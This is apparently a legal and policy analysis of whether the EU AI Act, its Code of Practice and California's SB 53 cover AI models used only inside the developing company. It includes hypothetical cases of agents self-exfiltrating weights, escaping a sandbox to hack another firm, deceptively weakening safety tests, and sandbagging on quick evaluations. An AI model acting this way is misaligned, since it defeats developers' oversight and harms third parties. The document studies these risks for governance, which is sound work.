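The Code makes the objection harder for signatories to use. For most dangers, a signatory lists candidates and analyses them, considering their impact on the market and spread along the value chain, among other factors. But signatories must identify four risks for every model the Code covers, without going through that process: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes these as risks that providers must always assess. The drafters judged loss of control to be a systemic risk when they included it, so a signatory cannot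 leave it out merely because a model has no customers.

However, the Code cannot change the Act's definition. Its recitals refer readers with doubts about the appendix to Article 3(65) and to the Act's definition of risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A signatory could therefore assess the risk of losing control of an isolated model and conclude that it is very low. Signatories also decide how much risk is acceptable, as CSET points out, although they must set their criteria in advance. A developer that has not signed could make the whole Article 3(65) argument to the Commission.

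For Model A, the objection is weak even without the Code. The European Commission's *Recital 110* states that systemic risks can arise along a model's entire lifecycle, and *Recital 114* calls for appropriate measures throughout it. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission starts the lifecycle at the first large pre-training run, when a model learns from a huge body of data. Model A's six months of internal use therefore fall within the lifecycle of a model that the company goes on to sell. Model B's developer can also argue that the Act does not apply to a model it never releases, but that dispute concerns the Act's scope, not the meaning of systemic risk.

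### Three internal cases

Three invented cases show how the definitions work in practice. In each, the agent runs on Model B inside the company.

In the first case, an agent repairing a storage fault copies Model B's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) to a server where it has no permission to put them. Monitoring software flags the copy, and an engineer deletes it within an hour.

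In the second, an agent maintains the safety tests for the next model the company plans to sell. Over 200 sessions it removes hard questions and lowers pass marks. It gives a plausible reason each time, and human reviewers approve every change.

In the third, an agent leaves its sandbox to look for a dataset, breaks into a small German hosting company and corrupts its customers' files. Staff discover this the next day and shut the agent down. The damage comes to $5 million.

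| Element | Copied weights | Weakened tests | $5 million attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: developer's use of a frontier model | Met | Met | Met |
| SB 53: listed conduct | Arguable | Arguable | Met |
| SB 53: single incident | Met | Not met by the edits, but a later disaster could meet it | Met |
| SB 53: more than 50 people or $1 billion | Not met; no harm | Not met; no harm yet | Not met; 0.5% of the threshold |
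| Code: people lose reliable control | Risk present; shutdown worked | Met for directing the model | Met until discovery |
| Article 3(65): spread across the value chain | Doubtful | Met if the next model goes on sale | Doubtful |

SB 53's definition concerns risk, so an event without a disaster can still be evidence that a catastrophic risk exists.

**Copied weights.** Whether the agent evaded its developer's control depends partly on who owned the server. If it belonged to someone else, the agent probably evaded control, at least for an hour. If it was in the company's own data centre, the company never lost control of the hardware. Copying the weights might be theft if a person did it, but theft normally requires intent, and SB 53 does not explain how to establish intent in a model. Because an engineer intervened, it would be hard to say that there was no meaningful human intervention.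 Nobody was harmed, but the developer would still have to consider what the copy could have done if nobody had noticed, which depends on Model B's abilities and on whether the server had internet access.

The Code fits this case better. Its glossary counts a model gaining access to its own weights in secure storage as self-exfiltration, so the agent did not need to remove them. The Code also names self-replication as a cause of loss of control. The company never lost the ability to shut the model down, so this was a near miss, and the Code includes near misses in the information that signatories consider when they identify risks.

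**Weakened tests.** SB 53 does not define "evading", so it is unclear whether an agent evades control when it deceives human reviewers into approving all its edits. It arguably does, because large developers must also describe how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight, and it would be odd if deceiving reviewers counted as circumventing oversight but not as evading control.

The single-incident requirement looks like a bigger obstacle, but a disaster caused by a different model can meet it. The 200 small edits are not one event, and none of them hurts anybody. But suppose the next model passes the weakened tests, goes on sale and helps somebody release a pathogen that kills hundreds. The release is a single incident, and the company's use of Model B materially contributed to it.

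It is harder to say whether the company could foresee this. The sabotage would hide the risk by making the model look safer in the company's tests than it really was. But Stix and colleagues published a very similar scenario in 2025, so a large developer would struggle to call it unforeseeable.

Model B's behavior would count as loss of control under the Code because staff could not reliably direct it, even though they could still shut it down. It was doing something other than the job they had given it. This would count even if the agent had no plan and only had a flawed idea of a good test, since the Code names misalignment with human intent as one cause. The word "evading" in SB 53 is much harder to apply to an unintentional mistake.

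The $5 million attack has almost everything SB 53 requires. The agent carried out a cyberattack without supervision, evaded its developer's control and did real damage in a single incident, but the damage is far below the threshold of more than $1 billion. Even 201 separate attacks of the same size, which would cost $1.005 billion together, would not reach the threshold, because it applies to each incident. If one group of agents hit 201 companies in one night, a court would have to decide whether that was one incident, a word the statute does not define. The developer would also have to consider whether the agent could have broken into a hospital network or a payment system as easily as it broke into the hosting company. If so, there may have been a catastrophic risk even though the actual damage was modest.

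This case meets the Code's definition of loss of control, whatever the damage cost, because for a day nobody at the company knew where the agent was, so nobody could reliably direct it or shut it down. Cyber offence, another of the Code's four specified risks, fits less well because it concerns large-scale, sophisticated attacks. Article 3(65)'s definition of systemic risk is harder to meet. A loss of $5 million at one hosting company is hardly a significant impact on the Union market, so the developer would have to consider what worse attacks were foreseeable. The harm also spread to the hosting company's customers, but not through products built on Model B. This is the only case with a European victim, but it is harder to call systemic than the weakened tests, which have not yet hurt anybody.

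## Whether the EU AI Act reaches a model that is never released

The Code's legal weight comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, so it matters legally for Model B only if the Act applies to that model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", because a company that follows one does not gain a presumption of compliance. A company could promise to apply the Code to all its models, but the AI Office could not use Article 55 to enforce that promise for a model outside the Act.

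Nobody has settled whether the Act covers a model that its developer never releases. The answer is fairly clear for a model that runs behind a product sold in Europe, and much less clear for one that only writes code and runs experiments.

### Systems and models

The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose models separately. A system is a model together with the software that lets it do something, such as an interface, tools and permissions. The coding agent that engineers run on Model B is a system.

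Article 2 of the EU AI Act sets its scope. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service in the Union, wherever the provider is based. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market. Point (b) covers deployers of AI systems in the Union, and point (c) covers providers and deployers elsewhere if their system's output is used in the Union. Neither (b) nor (c) mentions general-purpose models.

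"Placing on the market" means making a system or model available on the Union market for the first time. "Putting into service" applies only to systems and means supplying one for first use to a deployer or "for own use in the Union". The Act therefore expressly covers a company's own use of a system but has no equivalent wording for models. Article 55, which contains the duties relevant to loss of control, applies to providers of models, and most of the dispute comes from this mismatch.

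### The case for coverage

Pistillo starts with AI systems and describes four ways the Act could apply. The most direct relies on the words "own use". Suppose the company that built Model B gives engineers in its Munich office an agent that runs on it. The company would then have supplied a system for its own use in the Union, and the definition of an AI system does not depend on whether the users are employees or customers. Pistillo notes that nobody yet knows how authorities will interpret "in the Union".

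A more ambitious argument is that a company might also place an agent on the market by giving it to its own staff. The Act defines making available as supply for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, describes commercial activity as supply in a business-related context, and the EU's 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation includes goods that a trader uses in its own business. Pistillo doubts that this reading respects the natural meaning of the phrase. It would also leave almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

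The other two routes depend on where people use the system or its output. Under point (b), the Munich engineers' use of the agent could make the company a deployer in the Union, even if it built the agent in California. Under point (c), an agent that stays in California could be covered if staff in Munich use its research results.

Even if all four arguments are right, they show only that the Act covers the system, and the Act requires little for a system that is not high-risk. Its provider and deployer must support their staff's AI literacy, a duty that the July amendment softened, and must obey the Act's prohibitions, such as the new one on generating intimate images of people without their consent. Neither rule would help a company keep control of a research agent. To show that Article 55 applies, Pistillo needs to connect the system to the model inside it.

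According to Recital 97, a paragraph in the AI Act's preamble that explains its articles, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". A model on its own cannot read a code base or launch a training run, so nearly every important internal use requires a system. If putting the agent to work in Munich counts as putting it into service, the company has also placed Model B on the market, and the duties for models apply. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than stretching the definition of placing on the market. Kwon and Casper also conclude that a general-purpose model is covered once it is part of a covered system.

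Pistillo also argues that if the Act excluded general-purpose models in internal use and the systems built on them, the most capable systems would face the fewest rules, because the Act would still cover in-house systems built on weaker, specialised models. This anomaly is smaller than it seems, because a reading of Article 2(1) that excludes the model need not exclude the system. The agent could remain covered as a system while Model B was exempt from the duties for models.

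The argument from recital 97 has two more serious weaknesses, one of which is geographic. Own use counts only "in the Union", so if the company lets only its Californian staff use Model B, it has not put the agent into service in the Union. Point (c) might still cover the agent if its output is used there. But the recital depends on the company making the system available or putting it into service, so sending a research result to Munich would not obviously bring the model under the Act. A developer could weaken the case for coverage by keeping its European staff off the model.

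The other weakness is the status of recitals. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital can help interpret a legal rule but cannot depart from it. Pistillo cites these cases against recital 109, which appears to excuse anyone who merely uses a model for scientific research, even if the model was not developed for that. A developer could cite the same cases against recital 97. Under Article 2(1), the Act covers a model when its provider places it on the market, and Article 3 defines placing on the market as supply on the Union market. The developer would argue that a recital cannot turn a company's use of its own model into supply. The reply would be that the recital only explains what counts as supply, and a court could reasonably accept either view.

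### Purely internal processes

Recital 97 also contains the developer's best argument, in a sentence that Pistillo quotes in a footnote. The duties for models "should in any case not apply" when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and the rights of natural persons are not affected. The words "in any case" suggest that this exception overrides the rule about building a model into a system. So even if Model B runs inside an agent, whether the duties apply also depends on what the agent is for.

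The exception applies only if the model's internal use is not essential to anything the company offers to outsiders and does not affect anyone's rights. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list examples of placing a model on the market. The last example is a model used internally, provided that the process is essential to something the company offers to outsiders or affects people's rights in the Union. This is almost exactly the logical opposite of the exception, with only the words "in the Union" added. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the position.

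Pistillo cites this example to support a broad reading of "placing on the market", but quotes only the words "internal processes" and leaves out the conditions. Those conditions imply that the Commission regards some internal use as placing on the market and other internal use as outside the rules.

Neither the recital nor the guidelines define "essential". On a narrow reading, a model is essential if the company could not keep providing its current products after switching the model off today. A model that checks every answer from a commercial chatbot would probably be essential, but Model B, which writes code for next year's products, would not. On a broad reading, a model is essential if the company could not develop its products without it. Research agents might already meet that test at a company like Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the new code, although people could presumably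 have written much of it more slowly.

The wording favours the narrow reading. The recital refers to "providing" a product, not to developing one, and in the Commission's other examples the model is available to somebody outside the company. The broad reading fits the purpose of Article 55 better, since a model used to build the next product can pass its faults on to that product. The broad reading will also become more plausible as companies hand more of their research over to models. A developer that could no longer train a competitive model without Model B would find it hard to argue that Model B is not essential.

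The condition about rights could bring in more internal uses than one would expect. If the company used Model B to screen job applications in Munich, it would affect the applicants' rights even though no customer was involved. An agent that analysed European customers' conversations to prepare training data would arguably affect their right to data protection. But the condition concerns the effects of the process for which the company uses the model, not of every accident the model might cause, so it does not bring in a model merely because the model could escape control and threaten everybody's rights. That broader reading would also leave the exception with almost nothing to cover among the most capable models.

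### The research exclusions

A developer can also rely on the Act's research exclusions. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company specifically develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Agents running on Model B carry out experiments, so the company could argue that this exclusion covers them.

Pistillo's main reply is that "specifically" and "sole" make the exclusion narrow. The company must have built the model for scientific research and must use it for nothing else. Model B also writes ordinary code, and a general-purpose model is by nature hard to present as built for one purpose. Recital 25 of the EU AI Act supports this reading, because under it any other system that a company may use for research remains subject to the Act. Because the exclusion covers "AI systems or AI models", Pistillo leaves open whether a system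 built only for science could qualify even though the model inside it is general-purpose.

He also argues that much AI research is not "scientific" in the relevant sense. Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately, and the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, draws a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes pilot plants and full-scale production. Pistillo takes two tests from this, the scale of the work and its purpose. Training a small model to misbehave in order to study the fault would be scientific. So would OpenAI's experiment with a model similar to GPT-2, in which researchers forced most of the parameters to zero to make its computations easier to follow. Work on training methods that fix weaknesses in current products, or on using chips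 more efficiently, would be product-oriented.

The analogy with REACH, the EU's chemicals law, is useful but not very strong. Pistillo concedes that science can be done on an enormous scale, as at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and that a general finding may end up in the next commercial model. The EU's data protection law may also be a better comparison, and one of its recitals counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. The words "sole purpose" exclude Model B even without the analogy, which would matter more for a model that the company used only for research.

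Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development activity regarding systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Pistillo notes that this means research on a model, not research that the model carries out. The exclusion would cover the training and testing of Model B up to 1 March, but not the work that Model B does for the company afterwards, because internal use puts the agent into service. A developer could answer that only placing on the market counts for models, since Article 2(1) never mentions putting a model into service. But Article 2(8) uses both phrases for systems and models together, which weakens that answer.

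A company may use a model while still developing it. Anthropic's staff, for example, used snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 while the company was still training it. The exclusion in Article 2(8) could therefore cover one activity but not another involving the same model on the same day. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company that tries out an agent on its engineers' actual work could have trouble describing the trial as excluded testing.

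The exclusion that helps Model B's developer most is in Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose model and leaves out models that a company uses for "research, development or prototyping activities" before it places them on the market. This exclusion is not limited to scientific research and doesn't mention putting into service. Huxiu's legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026, roughly "When unreleased AI models enter the law's field of vision") argues that this definition, combined with those of "provider" and "placing on the market", makes the duties for models depend on market placement and leaves a structural gap for models still in research.

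Recital 97 narrows this exclusion too, to models used before market placement for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A model that also drafts contracts for the legal department would not qualify. It is also unclear how "before" applies to Model B, which the company never means to release. The model could count as permanently pre-release, or it could have no pre-release period at all. And if recital 97's rule about systems applies, the company placed Model B on the market when its agents started work, which would have ended the exclusion. So Article 3(63) alone does not settle whether the Act covers Model B, because a court would first have to decide whether internal use counts as placing on the market.

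### What the authorities have done since 2025

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines and assess each case individually. A developer that disagrees with the Commission's reading of "essential" would therefore have to be ready to argue the point in court.

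EU legislators did not settle this question when they amended the Act in July 2026. They changed two paragraphs of Article 2 and added another, all on unrelated subjects. They left Articles 2(1), 2(6) and 2(8) unchanged, along with the definitions of placing on the market, putting into service and a general-purpose model. Article 75 now makes the AI Office solely responsible, with some exceptions, for supervising AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. That responsibility extends to a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking. Legislators therefore considered companies that use systems built on their own models, but these include companies whose staff use their own public chatbots, so the rule does not show that the Act covers models that nobody outside the company can use.

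*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Huxiu reports that on 29 August Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed the first formal information requests, which concerned systemic risk and went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

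In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that broke into other organisations' systems during the summer. The companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the Office found them insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

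Because both companies sell other models in Europe, the AI Office can request information about how they monitor their agents without first deciding whether the Act covers a model that they have not released. No court had ruled on that question by mid-October. The Office may not want a quick ruling, since it prefers to talk to companies first. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, it has relied mainly on technical discussions with them and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

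Lawyers still disagree. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents at all. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that a model is outside the Act's scope because it stays in-house. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report its July incident but may not require reports of similar incidents in future.

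### Model A before and after release

The Act plainly covers Model A from 1 July, when it goes on sale in the EU. The company's obligations from January to June, when only its staff used the model, are less clear.

The European Commission's answer depends on the model's lifecycle, which starts with pre-training and includes any later development by the provider, before or after release. The Commission expects providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously during the lifecycle, with more thorough checks before key decisions. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations. Because companies plan their computing power in advance, this duty could arise for Model A before training begins. If the provider argues that the model poses no systemic risk and the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from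 when the model met the threshold, not from its release.

Recital 97 supports the opposite view, because under it the duties for models apply "once" the provider places them on the market. On a strict reading, the company is not yet Model A's provider in May, since a provider is by definition somebody who places a model on the market or has done so. In practice, the AI Office would struggle to penalise the company in May for neglecting its duties for a model that it might still decide not to release. After 1 July, however, the AI Office could ask for the risk assessments from January onwards, and the company could not write them retrospectively. A company that plans to sell in Europe should therefore behave as if the Act already applied.

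If the company cancelled the release in June, Model A would be in the same position as Model B. Whether the duties the company had been observing for months still applied would then depend on the disputed rules for internal use, even though the model and its work had not changed. The Commission's *General FAQ* explicitly ties notification to the plan to release, asking providers to notify the Commission of models that are "to be placed on the EU market".

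The broad view of the lifecycle also matters after release, because the Commission does not treat different stages of development as different models. If a company sells Model A and its researchers keep a version that never refuses requests, both versions come from the same pre-training run and belong to the same lifecycle. Keeping the second version in-house does not take it outside the Act.

### Model B, with and without a product

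Model B has its own pre-training run and is never released. To show that the Act's duties for models apply, the AI Office would have to succeed on all four of the following points. It would have to show that the company uses an agent running on Model B in the Union, or find some other way to count its use as market placement. It would have to persuade a court that recital 97 allows this to be treated as placing the model on the market. It would also have to show that the agent's work is essential to a product or affects people's rights in the Union, and that the research exclusions do not apply. The company has the better case at present for a model that writes code and runs experiments, especially if only its American staff use the model. Its case would be much weaker if the Munich office used Model B to choose whom to hire.

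The Act might also cover Model B if Model B were related to a model on sale. Suppose the company trains a smaller model on Model B's outputs, a technique called distillation, and sells the smaller model in Europe. The Commission cites distillation as one reason it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and it therefore interprets "model" broadly. It does not say that a large model and its distilled copy are the same model, but the AI Office could argue that they share a lifecycle, which would bring Model B under the Act because the smaller model is on sale.

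Now suppose the company sells a customer-service assistant in the EU, and Model B reads every draft answer and blocks the dangerous ones. The assistant runs on another model, and customers have no access to Model B. The Act almost certainly covers Model B, because the company has built it into a system that it offers on the Union market. This is the ordinary case in recital 97 and doesn't depend on the disputed meaning of "own use". The exception for internal processes does not apply, because checking the answers is an essential part of the service. The research exclusions don't apply either, because the company is now using Model B to run a product.

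The duties would then also cover Model B's use in the research department, because the Commission treats it as one model throughout its lifecycle. The company would have to consider the risks from agents that run experiments on Model B as well as the risks from the checks on customers' answers. A company that wants to keep its most capable model outside the Act therefore has a perverse incentive to use it only for research, where a loss of control could affect every later model.

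The result would be uncertain again if Model B only reviewed the assistant's code once a week and suggested improvements. The assistant would keep working without Model B, so the company could still call this an internal process on the narrow reading of "essential". It could not do so on the broad reading, at least if the assistant would soon become unsafe or obsolete without the weekly changes.

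## What the EU Code of Practice asks of a developer using its own model

Several of the Code's measures refer to developing a model, making it available on the market, and using it. The glossary in the European Commission's published text defines use as use of the model "by the Signatory or other actors". The Act has no definition of "use" that would override this one, so engineers who write code with Model B are using it in the Code's sense. The rest of this section assumes that the company behind Models A and B has signed the Code and applies it to both, whatever the courts eventually decide about Model B.

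### The Framework

A signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it assesses and limits systemic risk across its models. Measure 1.1 requires the signatory to consider the models it is "developing, making available on the market, and/or using", so the company cannot omit Model B just because it has no customers.

The Framework sorts risks into tiers. For loss of control and the other three risks that the Code always covers, a signatory must set measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities. For example, a company might have one tier for models that can do a day of an AI researcher's work unaided and another for models that can do a month of it. For each tier, the company describes the safeguards it would need.

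The company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached by any of its existing models, including those it does not sell. If Model B reaches a new tier in March, the company should revise the estimate. It does not need to name the model, but the AI Office could infer from a close reading of the revision that the company has a model more capable than its products.

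The company must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it is building a model above the Act's threshold, and at least two weeks before release. It must then review the Framework at least once a year after release, or earlier if, for example, a near miss suggests that one of its models poses an unacceptable risk. The review covers how the company uses its models now and how it expects to use them over the next 12 months. The Framework is the only document under the Code that the AI Office can normally expect to receive before staff start using a new model.

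### How much testing, and when

The Code's full risk assessment has four steps. The company identifies the systemic risks a model could pose, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again.

For this analysis, evaluators need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests giving them at least 20 business days for most evaluations. They must use methods that bring out the model's full abilities and reduce the chance that it deceives them by underperforming. Independent outside evaluators must also take part, unless the company has looked for qualified ones and found none, or the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed.

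A signatory must complete this process at least before placing the model on the market. It must repeat the process if it has good reason to think its justification for calling the risks acceptable no longer holds, for example because the model's use has changed materially. But that justification is part of the Model Report, which the company writes for release. If staff start using Model B to train other models, this rule does not clearly require a full assessment, because Model B has no report to revise.

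Before a model is released, the Code requires only "lighter-touch model evaluations", such as automated tests, at trigger points the company chooses. The company can base these points on time, training computation, stage of development, who has access, or which tools and permissions the model gets, and it must explain its choice in the Framework.

Lighter tests do not have to meet the standards for full evaluations, so outside evaluators and precautions against a model hiding its abilities are both optional. Leaving those precautions optional is a serious weakness for managing loss-of-control risk, because a scheming model could appear safe on a quick automated test by doing badly on purpose. The company would then have no duty to test further until it prepared for release.

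If lighter tests or a serious incident raise concerns, the Code requires the company to deepen its assessment or carry out the full one. A company that found in February that Model A could copy itself to other servers could not properly wait until June to investigate. This requirement helps only if the lighter tests find the problem.

### Permission to proceed

Measure 4.2 is much stricter. A signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The rule has no exception for models that stay inside the company. Read literally, it requires the company to have found the risk of losing control of Model B acceptable before the first engineer uses the model on 1 March.

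This is hard to reconcile with the timetable. The company must base its decision at least on what it learns from identifying and analysing the risks, which are the first two steps of the full assessment. If it must complete the full assessment before internal use, the deadline "before placing the model on the market" has little purpose for a model like Model A, which staff use for six months before release. If it does not have to, it can use Model A from January to June without the decision that Measure 4.2 requires for that use.

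A company could argue that Measure 4.2 applies only when the timetable requires a full assessment. Release would then be the first decision to need formal approval, and internal use would be subject only to lighter tests. But on that reading, the words "development" and "use" would add almost nothing before release, and nothing for Model B. The Model Report must also describe how the company decided to proceed with development and use, which is possible only if the company made those decisions. For Model A, it made them months before writing the report.

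The Code cannot be read as requiring the complete assessment at every step either, because Measure 4.2 covers development too, and nobody can evaluate a model before training it. A decision to start training has to rest on forecasts, plans and experience with earlier models. The Code also allows a signatory to reuse the parts of earlier assessments that still fit, and recital (c) calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk at each point in the lifecycle.

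The most sensible reading is therefore that the company must make a decision before each stage, based on evidence that fits that stage's risk. Before staff use a modest successor to a model the company already sells, updating the old assessment may be enough. Before agents get access to the company's private code and training cluster, the evidence should come close to a full assessment, because those agents can already cause the kind of harm the assessment covers.

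Recital (i) supports this reading. In it, signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and accept that fast progress in AI makes "purposive interpretation" particularly important. This means following a rule's aim where its wording leaves room. Loss of control can happen inside the company, so an interpretation that let staff use Model B for years without any decision about its risks would defeat that aim.

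The recital has less bearing on the timetable. Measure 4.2 includes the word "use", but the sentence that sets the deadline for the full assessment does not, and a general appeal to purpose is a weak reason to add a deadline that the text leaves out. The words "at least" before that deadline make it a minimum, so a signatory may assess earlier, and the AI Office may encourage it to. But it would be difficult to argue that a signatory was in breach merely for using Model A on 1 January without a full assessment. The AI Office would have a stronger complaint if the company could not show that it had made a decision, or if its evidence was clearly inadequate given what the agents could do.

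The AI Office could also raise the issue through the Framework. A company can make the first internal use a trigger for testing, since the Code lists access and permissions as possible triggers. If a company's Framework has triggers only for training computation, the Office could reasonably ask why, because an agent becomes more dangerous when it gets access to the training cluster, even without further training. The signatories' taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which exists to apply the Code coherently, could also settle the question for all signatories without changing the text.

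If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must fix this before proceeding. Measure 4.2 requires it to withhold the model from the market, restrict it or recall it as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. These steps do not include suspending internal use or pausing training, although the general rule implies both. The decision must also include a safety margin that allows for, among other things, someone or something circumventing the safeguards. For an internal agent that maintains its own monitoring software, that margin should be wide.

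### AI models as insider threats

The security measures depend less on release than the assessment rules do. The company must maintain them throughout the model's lifecycle, until it publishes the model's parameters or securely deletes them. Model B therefore needs protection from the start, and still needs it after staff stop using the model. The only exemption is for a model less capable than one that anybody can download. The company may introduce the measures in stages as the model becomes more capable.

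Every signatory must define which attackers it intends to keep out. These must include outside groups roughly as capable as ten professional hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They must also include insiders. The term normally refers to people, such as a disgruntled employee or an industrial spy, but the Code's glossary extends it to hostile operations by "AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources, such as a model removing its own parameters. An agent running on Model B can therefore be an insider threat, as can the engineer who launched it.

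Appendix 4 turns this into security objectives, with a standard measure for each. To protect unreleased parameters, a signatory keeps a register of every place where it stores them, encrypts them, and sets up alerts for copying to devices it doesn't manage. It authorises the people and programs that may access the parameters and reviews their access at least every six months. To stop a model from removing its own parameters, it runs the model in a sandbox. It also monitors its networks for suspicious activity and has a security team to respond. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that meets the same objective, but it must justify the change in the Model Report.

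These measures would work fairly well in the hypothetical case of the agent that copies Model B's parameters to an unauthorised server. The copying would set off an alert, and the register would show that the server should not hold a copy. The company must also consider programs, not just people, when it grants access, which matters for an agent that works through other programs.

They would do much less against the agent that weakens the safety tests over 200 sessions. The Code treats sabotage by models as an insider threat, but the only measure it lists specifically against sabotage is checking training data for signs of tampering. That would not catch an agent that removes hard questions from a test or edits the code of a monitoring program. The security commitment is mainly about keeping parameters from leaving the company, and a saboteur does not need to take them.

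It is also unclear whether the definition covers a careless agent. It includes hostile operations and accidental leaks, but an agent that weakens tests because it misunderstands what makes a good test is doing neither. METR's findings suggest that such behaviour is more common than plotting, since the agents it studied mostly broke rules to finish their tasks. Some of the listed measures also do not transfer to models. A company can check an engineer's background, but the closest equivalent for a model is the evaluation that the Code requires in full only before release.

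### What the report on a released model reveals

The company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places a model on the market. The Office may accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the full one if it thinks the company is acting in good faith. The company may not redact anything except where national security law requires it.

The report covers past internal use. Under Measure 7.1(2), the company describes "how the model has been used and is expected to be used", including to develop, oversee or evaluate models. For Model A, the company would have to report that agents running on the model carried out experiments and helped to train its successors from January to June. Under Measure 7.1(3), it also describes the versions of the model in use and how their safeguards and risks differ. The report must include any helpful-only version that researchers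 have but customers never see.

Under Measure 7.3(4), the company also outlines how it plans to improve the model in the following six months, and the outline must cover any help from other AI models or systems. The company describes how future versions and more advanced models may differ from current ones, and which new safeguards it plans. If the company plans to use Model B to improve Model A, the outline should mention Model B. The report should also mention Model B if it graded Model A's answers in the safety evaluations, because the report explains how the company ran and scored them.

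Measure 7.5 requires developers to provide information about material changes in the risks. One of the Code's examples is a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read. This would be a warning for a developer that relies on the reasoning to monitor its agents. Mills's sources described a similar change in the newest internal models.

The usefulness of these disclosures depends largely on how fully the company answers. The plans for the next six months need only a "high-level description", and "our internal models will assist with research" might be enough. The interim report contains the justification for the decision to release and the material changes in risk, but not the description of internal use or the plans, which can arrive up to three weeks after release. The rules still help, because an official who reads that agents have trained successor models since January can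 ask which agents, with what permissions and under whose supervision.

After release, the company must also monitor the model until it leaves the market. The monitoring must include any systems built on the model that the company itself deploys, since the company can be a deployer under the AI Act. Agents that staff run on Model A would therefore be monitored under the Code from 1 July, but not in June, when they did the same work. Independent evaluators get access to the most capable version on the market and to the version of it with the fewest safeguards. They have no right to access a more capable version that the company keeps for its own staff.

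### Models A and B, date by date

Suppose the company had no earlier model on the market and learned on 1 September that Model A would pass the Act's threshold. It then had two weeks to notify the Commission and four more weeks to approve its Framework. On 1 November, it learned that Model B would also pass the threshold.

| Date | Model A: what the AI Office receives | Model B: what the AI Office receives |
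|---|---|---|
| 15 September | Notification that the model will pass the threshold | Nothing |
| 13 October | Framework approved; copy due within five business days | The same Framework, which must take account of models in internal use |
| 15 November | Nothing new | A notification, if the company plans to sell the model in the EU or takes the broad view of the duty |
| 1 January | Nothing; internal use begins | Nothing |
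| 1 March | Nothing | Nothing; internal use begins |
| 1 July | Model Report, with the history of internal use | A mention in Model A's report, if the company uses Model B to develop or evaluate Model A |
| 22 July | Latest date for the full report, if the Office accepted an interim one | Nothing |
| 1 January, a year after internal use of Model A began | Six-month update, if Model A is still among the company's most capable models on the market | Nothing |
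| At any time | Report of a serious incident; updates to the Framework | The same |

The AI Office would therefore know about Model A before anyone used it, but would learn how staff had used it only after six months. The company must keep records of its main risk decisions and produce them on request, so the Office could ask in May what the company had decided in January. It might not know to ask about Model B.

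The six-monthly updates widen the gap as models improve, because they cover only the company's most capable models on the market. If Model B is a year ahead of Model A, the AI Office gets regular updates only on Model A. An incident involving Model B could still lead to an update of Model A's report, since the Code lists incidents and near misses in a "similar model" as grounds for one. But a similar model must have materially similar abilities, so the further ahead Model B is, the less likely an incident involving it is to change Model A's report.

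These dates depend partly on the dispute about the Act's scope, because the Code takes the meaning of "placing on the market" from the Act. If the AI Office showed that the company placed Model B on the market on 1 March by putting agents to work in Munich, the full assessment and the Model Report would have been due by that date. The timing gap would close for Model B, and its report would be due four months before the company reports on Model A. So even a company that has promised to follow the Code for every model has to answer the question of scope before it can know its deadlines.

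The wait would be shorter if the company already sold a predecessor of Model A, because its six-monthly updates would then have to cover plans for more advanced models and the use of Models A and B to develop the predecessor further. This is more likely at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which release models often.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's list of 21 signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Mistral AI. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on it. The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many companies the chapter affects, because the chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and the Commission allows providers to sign it even if they have no such model and no plans for one.

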